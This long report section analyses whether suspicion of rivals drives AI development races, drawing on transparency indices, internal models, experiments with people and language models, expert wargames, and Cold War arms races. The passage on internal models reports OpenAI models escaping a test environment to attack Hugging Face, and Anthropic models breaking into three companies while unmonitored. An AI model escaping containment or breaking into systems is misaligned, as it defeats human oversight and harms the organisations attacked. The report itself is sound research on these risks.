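When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work in public, partly because allowing this helped the companies recruit talent. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition.

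Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed in 2025. The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI that year, and xAI scored only 14. But scores also fell at companies in both editions, by 29 points at Meta, 14 at OpenAI, 6 at Google and 5 at Anthropic. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model, but not in 2025.

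The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Legal risk is the most likely reason for hiding training data. A company that lists its sources makes it easier for others to sue, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Figures on computing power are more useful to rivals, who could judge from them how efficient a developer's methods are. Usage figures are ordinary commercial secrets.

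Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had middling disclosure scores, well above the 14 given to the image-generation company Midjourney. This suggests that suspicion of rivals isn't the main cause of secrecy, since the companies at the frontier would then be the most secretive. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses generally did well, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much each company chooses to prioritise it. However, IBM has less of a lead to protect than a frontier developer, so its score is a poor guide to how much a frontier developer could reveal without endangering its lead.

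Scores like these can't establish a motive. *Silent Updates* (2026), which proposes a similar scorecard for what companies disclose after releasing a model, cautions that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or an intention to deceive.

Changes to safety frameworks offer more of a clue. In these documents, developers promise to test their models for catastrophic dangers and say what they will do if they find any. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and checked whether a reader of each company's own summary would learn what had changed. Of the significant changes, 64 per cent were not clear from the summaries, and 30 per cent were left out altogether. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a promise, and 70 per cent of these were not clear from the summaries, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened one. Anthropic has published a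 marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the doubtful cases. No second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is still informative. A vague summary is a poor way to hide a change from rivals, who can compare the two versions themselves, as Zhu did. Customers, journalists and officials are more likely to rely on the summary, so concern for the company's reputation explains the omissions better than suspicion does. Carelessness may contribute, since people writing a summary may list only the changes they had in mind, but it would not explain why summaries omit weakened promises more often.

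The law does little to prevent this. When large developers significantly modify their frameworks, California requires them to publish the new version and justify the changes within thirty days. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must send their updates to its AI Office. Neither group has to list every promise it has changed.

Companies also differ in what they publish about their models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people or other AI systems a chance to spot dangerous plans, but only if the written reasoning is readable and honest. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checked whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published five measures of how well this reasoning can be monitored. None had published all five, but at least one company had published each measure. OpenAI even reported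 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become notably harder to monitor. Once one company has published a measure, its competitors can't easily argue that publishing it would give away too much. The gaps are more likely due to the lack of a common standard, the effort involved and the possible embarrassment.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the most important secrets concern models that the public can't use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop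 training new ones. Outsiders had already seen signs of these models' power when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Safety seems the best explanation for holding these models back, since the companies are giving up sales and their own staff are worried. Withholding a model also stops rivals from copying its answers, so safety may not be the only motive. But safety cannot explain why the companies keep using models that they consider too dangerous for customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." More likely, the companies use them because they speed up research and other valuable work. A company would want that whether it feared its rivals or only wanted to beat them. The employees were worried that executives would put profit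 before safety.

Companies sometimes apply weaker safeguards to the models they use internally. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI, who thinks the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they actually use their models. Developers have practical reasons to test models without safeguards, such as finding out what the models can do, so this practice is weak evidence of suspicion. But a rival or regulator that relied on the published tests could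 badly misjudge the danger.

A company can reveal some of its progress without revealing its methods. METR published a chart comparing Anthropic's internal models with its public ones. Brinton (2026) used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public* to calculate that the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on an index of AI capability between late February and late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier period when only a few could. Brinton argues that the gap makes the race worse, and that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research.

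Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a similar rule: a model would have to be available to the public for at least 90 days before its maker could use it to help build a successor. This extends an idea from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested a waiting period without the public release. Patel's rule would shorten the time in which a developer could race unseen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this lag makes pacing harder to sustain. However, the rule would also give rivals a model to copy, and give companies an incentive to release a dangerous model so that they could start work on the next one.

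A company that published an internal model's test scores and main uses would avoid both problems, because the model itself would stay private. Rivals would still learn how far ahead the company was. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a technology race, that knowledge makes the race less intense if the gap is large and more intense if it is small.

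## Experiments with people, language models and expert players

Researchers can separate fear of a rival from the desire to beat it by removing the prize and seeing whether people still attack each other.

### Attacks with nothing to win

In the pre-emptive strike game, two players each have some money and a button. Pressing the button costs a player a little and the opponent much more, but whoever presses first can't be attacked by the other. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Nobody profits from an attack, so players who press probably do so out of spite or because they expect the opponent is about to press.

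*Preemptive striking in individual and group conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which nearly half of players attacked when both sides had an attack button. When the opponent had no button, which left spite as the only likely motive for attacking, one of 26 players attacked. A later study with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that fear, not spite, leads people to attack in this game.

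Some people will harm someone who has given them no cause, simply because that person could harm them. The evidence that they plan for the worst case is weaker. A player who did so, following the maximin rule, would press at once, because a player loses far more by being attacked than by attacking. About half the players waited, so at most about half can have been following that rule.

In these studies, "fear" mainly means expecting to be attacked, which a player can do calmly. Stanford's business school describes experiments by its researcher Nir Halevy that examined a wider range of emotions in a similar game. Players struck more often when they faced a higher risk of attack, and in one study this was partly because they felt less hopeful. Of the five emotions Halevy examined, only hope reduced strikes.

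In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed a game in which the danger lasts longer. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. They ran four versions to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which led up to 80 per cent of players to strike in some conditions. Where players came to trust each other, hostility fell considerably.

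Groups behave in a similar way. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) found in *What Makes People Go to War?* that people attacked another group to protect their own, both pre-emptively and in retaliation. There was full peace when the experimenters removed the other group's ability to threaten them.

These games fit relations between armed states better than competition between companies, because a company can't normally wipe out a rival by acting first. They also don't let players choose whether to build up their own strength, which is the central choice in the suspicion argument.

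### Buying weapons that nobody needs

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added that choice to the deactivation game. They paired 228 students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" (called a "token" in the instructions) for a dollar. In any round, a player could also pay $1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If they had equal numbers, both players suffered this loss. If the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

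Rockets earned nothing and strikes cost money. If both players cared only about money and each knew this about the other, neither would ever arm or strike. Abbink and colleagues compared four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
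| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| The same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

Players in the basic version bought an average of seven rockets out of a possible 12, even though there was no prize to win. This is the best laboratory evidence that suspicion alone can start an arms race. Money could play a small part, since a player who expects an opponent to keep arming can save money by striking early instead of keeping up. But this motive also depends on expecting the worst of an opponent who has no good reason to arm.

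Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, because a player who attacked blindly might be the weaker one. But players who couldn't see a threat still bought as many rockets as those who could, apparently as insurance. If AI developers behave like this, secrecy might discourage a rival from sabotage without persuading it to slow down.

Small visible leads were dangerous. In the basic version, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the leader struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead. In the version with a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Close public races are similarly dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. However, the players created these gaps themselves, so pairs that were more peaceful to begin with may simply have ended up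 further apart.

Trade gave the players a reason not to strike each other. In each round they could bargain over $7, which they lost if they failed to agree or if either had struck. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent, but spending on rockets, which served as insurance, did not fall.

When a weaker side is catching up, the stronger side may be tempted to attack first. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022), a declining power chooses between accepting a rising power's offer and fighting before its own chances get worse. Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when they could communicate and when they met repeatedly. A state that expects a rival's AI project to overtake its own faces a similar choice, but may face it only once.

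### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reintroduced the prize in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game is based on Han and colleagues' model of a race in which developers copy successful rivals. They recruited people online, paired them and told them they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy".

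1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
2. Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. Both then see what the other chose, how far each has progressed and how much risk each has built up.
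4. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
5. The player who is further ahead wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, they share the prize.
6. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

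The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six out of nine rounds would face a 40 per cent chance.

The maximum determines how much trust a player needs. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each player makes the same choice throughout. Two Safe players then average 59 points each, while a Safe player gets 5.4 against an Unsafe one. Before counting setbacks, an Unsafe player gets 121.6 against a Safe rival and 68 against an Unsafe one. The table subtracts the average loss from setbacks. This report's author calculated the trust thresholds in the last column using the formula from the simplest games.

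| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Chance of a Safe rival needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | No chance is high enough |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever a player believes about its rival. At 60 per cent, the game is a trust dilemma and suspicion could easily change a player's choice. At 90 per cent, a player should choose Safe unless it is almost certain that its rival will choose Unsafe.

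In this calculation, a player's choice also depends on what it counts as the worst case. A player who assumed the worst of its rival but used the average loss from setbacks would choose Unsafe at all three levels, because even at 90 per cent it would get 6.8 from Unsafe and 5.4 from Safe. If it also assumed that a setback would happen, it would expect to get nothing from Unsafe and would choose Safe at all three.

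### What the players did

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards. On average, these people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels.

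Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum of 10 per cent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controlled for the players' backgrounds. The groups were not closely matched, since 69 per cent of players in the group with the 10 per cent maximum came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with the 60 per cent maximum.

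These results suggest that players did not weigh payoffs carefully. Between the two higher risk levels, the trust in rivals needed to justify choosing Safe falls from 68 per cent to 3 per cent, yet behaviour did not change. Some players may have planned for the worst from their rivals. Others may have found the calculations too difficult, or paid more attention to the race than to the setback at the end.

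The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. For a player who had played Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6) if the rival had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. The regression they had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.28, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

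The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead.

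The reaction to a rival's last move supports the final step of the suspicion argument, in which one side sees the other rush and does the same, but it doesn't show that suspicion started the rush. By the second round, players had seen their rivals act and no longer had to guess what they would do. They may have chosen Unsafe to punish a rival's Unsafe move, copy a tactic that seemed to work or avoid losing the prize. A survey afterwards asked players whether they had expected their rivals to choose Safe or Unsafe, but Fernández Domingos and Han don't report the answers.

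Only the first move comes close to measuring suspicion, because players made it knowing nothing about their rival. Even that move is ambiguous, since opening with Unsafe is also an easy way to exploit a trusting rival. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could open with Unsafe, choose Safe for the other eight rounds and win by half a step. By the same nine-round calculation, this would earn an average of about 99 points even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. Some players who opened with Unsafe may therefore have expected their rivals to choose Safe and planned to take advantage.

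At the 90 per cent maximum, expecting the worst isn't a good reason to keep up either. A player certain that its rival would always choose Unsafe could make one Safe move, fall half a step behind and give up the prize. It would collect 16.6 points without any risk of a setback, compared with an average of 6.8 if it stayed level.

The game leaves out two dangers that matter in the AI debate: a shared catastrophe and a winner that uses its victory against the loser. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and the loser only misses the prize. The game can therefore test how players compete for a prize and react to a rival's conduct, but not how they respond to the fear of what a hostile rival would do with powerful AI. Everyone also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much having a rival increased Unsafe play.

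A better test of suspicion would keep these payoffs but tell some players that their rival had been careful in earlier races and tell others that their rival had been reckless. Yoder and Haynes varied initial trust, but their game didn't involve a race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game, with each model controlling both companies. They also wrote prompts that described a company's executive as believing either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that one firm can gain only at another's expense. Comparing these prompts would test suspicion more directly than the human experiment did, but the paper reports no results for them.

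Changing the description of the executive's willingness to take risks from the most cautious to the boldest raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A large difference between the cooperative and adversarial prompts might therefore show only that models follow their prompts.

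Without any such description, the models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Individual people's rates covered nearly the whole range, whereas each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play.

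Claude Opus 5 came closer than people did to the nine-round calculation. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. The two companies nearly always did the same thing because both were responding to the same level of risk, not because Claude was copying its rival. Real developers can also move together for a shared reason, such as a new chip or a rise in demand, without reacting to one another.

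Adding competitors to the race had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these figures are a poor test of theories that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

Pham and colleagues warn that a model can choose moves that look sensible without understanding the game. They tested this in detail on one small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. In a related test, they kept the rules the same but changed the story around the game and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with single letters. This shifted the share of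 Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points.

More capable models would probably keep track better, and Pham and colleagues didn't run the full audit on the seven models they compared. Even a perfect player's choices might not predict those of a company's executives, who have careers, investors and real rivals to think about. The results matter more for companies that let AI systems advise them on strategy, because a few words about a rival's character might change the advice.

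### Experts playing companies and states

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that gives players a much wider range of choices. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, every team divides its AI research effort between projects and can invent up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty, recruiting researchers or hacking a rival. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others' and can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

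*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three of its authors ran from 2020 onwards. Teams in the games tried to build AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Much of what happened resembles the chain of events in the suspicion argument.

- **Speed.** When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves, or left it until the end.
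- **Secrecy.** In most games, teams broke rules or promises in private while criticising others for doing so in public. One example is a company that signs a treaty against advancing AI before safety work is complete, then carries on in secret.
- **Safety.** In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its most advanced system the chance to wait. No team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern.
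- **Reaction.** In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

The games can't show how much of this came from suspicion. The rules gave teams goals to win and made advanced AI valuable, so even a team that fully trusted its rivals had a reason to hurry. Companies raced even when all research was public, which suggests that the prize mattered a great deal. Behaviour on the last turn is also weak evidence of how patient teams were, because a team that waits may never get another turn.

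In some games, trust changed while the technology and its rewards stayed much the same. When an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, the new president's team often abandoned the earlier strategy, and other states could no longer rely on existing agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these games tended to end badly. But the new president usually had different goals as well, so lost trust wasn't the only change.

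The exercises have serious limits as evidence, many of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They made the game mainly for teaching, and deliberately set it up so that companies would outrun governments that failed to act early. There was no comparison group. The facilitators had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the patterns rest on memory, and words such as "often" and "usually" don't stand for exact counts.

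The players were not representative of decision-makers either. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, but they were a majority of the players in only about 25. Many players came from circles that worry about AI risk. This might have made them more careful than real executives and, if so, their refusal to wait is more striking. It might also have led them to act out the race they expected.

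In Abbink and colleagues' rocket experiment, players attacked less when they couldn't see each other's weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, however, thought that in the exercises, building up cyber capabilities caused more instability than building up armed forces, possibly because teams could do it in secret. The difference may come from what the hidden capabilities could do. A player with hidden rockets could only deter or destroy an opponent, and might destroy itself by mistake. A team with hidden cyber capabilities could steal a rival's research and change the outcome of the race on the final turn, so its rivals had reason to worry even if nobody wanted a war.

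## Earlier races in which each side assumed the worst

People in experiments and role-playing exercises know that little will happen if they misjudge a rival. Governments have had to judge rivals when they thought their survival depended on it, and we now know from archives and memoirs what those rivals were doing. In the three cases below (the fear of a German atomic bomb, the American "gaps" in bombers and missiles, and the Soviet biological weapons programme), a government prepared for a rival effort that was far smaller than it feared or no longer existed.

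### The German atomic bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might lead to a bomb. Many of those who urged Britain and the United States to build one were Jewish refugees who feared that Hitler would get it first. Otto Frisch, who co-wrote the memorandum that began the British programme, later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that German scientists had very probably had it too. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) considers the fear reasonable. Germany committed to nuclear research early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

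American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. The warning also helped his campaign to speed up the American programme, though Wellerstein thinks he meant it.

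At about the same time, German leaders decided against a crash programme. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives as a further reason that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. German scientists went on studying reactors but never got one to sustain a chain reaction.

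American suspicion of Germany seems to have produced real haste only once people believed that an atomic bomb would work. The Americans had worried about a German bomb since 1939, yet by Ord's figures they spent only $15 million on their own programme in its first three years, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three. In between, a British report concluded that a bomb was practical. The American official who received it filed it away, and his scientists learned of its findings only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The United States had also entered the war by the time spending rose.

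The Allies did surprisingly little to check what the Germans were doing, although they went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not set up a dedicated intelligence group until late 1943. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making little progress. The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the enormous factories that a bomb would require.

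Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was indeed unlikely, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wrote that the Americans could not disregard the danger until someone had explained away every report that Germany had enough uranium. This comes very close to worst-case suspicion as defined at the start of this report, because Groves thought the danger improbable but declined to act on that judgment.

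Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents captured at Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wouldn't have one soon. He later called this evidence "irrefutable", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to Wellerstein, he was less sure at the time and wanted further investigation. Groves wasn't convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

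### Why the work continued

The Manhattan Project did not slow down as the German threat faded. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, and that month the project's workforce peaked at about 125,000. Most of these workers were building or running plants that the government had ordered when it feared Germany more, and no official seems to have proposed stopping.

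The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would harm their careers. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reason for leaving. But as a reader of Belfield's essay pointed out, the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information about Germany as he did, so secrecy can't be the main reason they stayed.

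Fear of Germany had helped to start the project, but officials also had other aims, and by 1944 these were enough to keep it going. Makhijani notes that officials considered a specific Japanese target, the fleet at Truk, while discussing the bomb's use against Germany only vaguely. In March 1944, Rotblat heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

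The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against its own staff and the public than against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of documents, which by common estimates saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Soviet scientists also guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when prominent physicists stopped appearing in the journals. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that hiding the general facts did nothing to prevent the arms race. Stalin had authorised a project in 1942, and he expanded it enormously after the bombing of Hiroshima.

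Secrecy may have done more to slow Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and the Germans, who had measured it wrongly, stayed dependent on heavy water. But the Soviets published correct measurements in a leading journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

The effect on safety was mixed. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might set fire to the air or the oceans, some of the best physicists in the country investigated and calculated that it couldn't. But wartime secrecy meant no outsider reviewed their work, and a later mistake that Ord describes is a good reason to wish someone had. In 1954, after years of further study, American bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that their Castle Bravo test would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion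 was three times as large, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. American analysts had few sources inside the Soviet Union, so they relied on glimpses at air shows and on guesses about how many planes Soviet factories could produce. In 1956, U-2 spy planes began to photograph Soviet airfields, and most of the expected bombers weren't there.

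Analysts made much the same mistake with missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. By the following summer, the CIA and the Air Force thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, and might have them by 1959 with a crash effort. These figures described what Soviet industry could build if it tried its hardest, but planners treated them as a forecast. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, feared that a surprise attack would destroy most American bombers on the ground.

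The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", though he had decided against a large build-up. Ellsberg recalled that the estimate that ended the scare in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles on a single site, when the United States had about forty. A declassified estimate from September of that year gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Either number was far too small for a disarming attack.

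Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet Union was not bent on conquest, because it had made no serious attempt to gain a decisive advantage in missiles during those years, its only chance to do so. By the same reasoning, a developer that could have overtaken its rivals but chose not to would have given them evidence of its intentions, provided they could see that it had the chance.

Worst-case estimates also suited some of the people who made and used them. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Army and Navy, whose estimates were lower, had little influence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and it is still unclear how much he believed in it. The government then classified the corrected estimate above top secret, so most people who had heard of the gap didn't learn that it was imaginary. Rendall and colleagues see a parallel with AI companies, which have privileged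 information about the technology and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats.

The correction did not slow the United States, which went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, or calm the Soviet Union. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet force was. Belfield suggests that the humiliation led the Soviets to test the largest bomb in history nine days later, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech more plausibly contributed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, since missiles in Cuba were a quick way to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed, although Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing a large gap tends to calm a race, but in this case the United States kept building as fast as before, and the revelation may have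 pushed the Soviet Union into a dangerous gamble.

Evidence about safety is clearer on the Soviet side. In October 1960, engineers hurrying to launch a new missile before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution worked on it while it was fuelled. It exploded, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and hid the truth for almost thirty years. The Americans deployed missiles before they had finished testing them, but they had adopted this policy in the mid-1950s, before the missile gap.

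### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly in response to an American programme that no longer existed.

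The United States gave up the weapon before its rival did, which is the kind of costly signal that theorists recommend, but the Soviets did not believe it. Without inspections, nothing the Americans did at their known laboratories could prove that they had no hidden ones. Suspicion only partly explains the Soviet programme. The programme had its own factories, and its officials and scientists, whose careers depended on it, could lobby for its growth. The convention also gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage if the Americans really had stopped.

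The programme had to be secret because it was illegal. Much of it operated under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which also carried out ordinary medical work. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, which hid from residents how they had caught the disease and where the danger lay. They gave the United States the same explanation when it asked.

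Some American scientists found the story plausible. The matter was not settled until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson began to trace the victims. Most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. By then the Soviet Union had spent another decade producing anthrax, at a new plant in Kazakhstan, even though the accident had killed its own citizens.

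The Sverdlovsk deaths can't show that suspicion made the laboratory careless, because accidents also happen in programmes that nobody is rushing. The link between suspicion and secrecy is firmer, because a government that had promised not to make such weapons could not admit the accident, and outside experts could not investigate it or help others learn from it.

A government can suspect a rival with good reason and still decide not to copy it. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention and spent more on defences against biological attack, but it did not resume making the weapons. It had other ways to deter an attack, including nuclear weapons, and it had already decided that biological weapons were of little military use.

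### How the INF Treaty contained suspicion

While the Soviet Union was hiding its biological programme, it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty had several overlapping rules that made cheating difficult.

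| Rule | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited to check the lists |
| Witnessed destruction | Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and returned to confirm that bases had closed |
| Short-notice visits | Each side could make 20 a year at first, falling to 15 and then 10; the host had nine hours to bring inspectors to the site they named |
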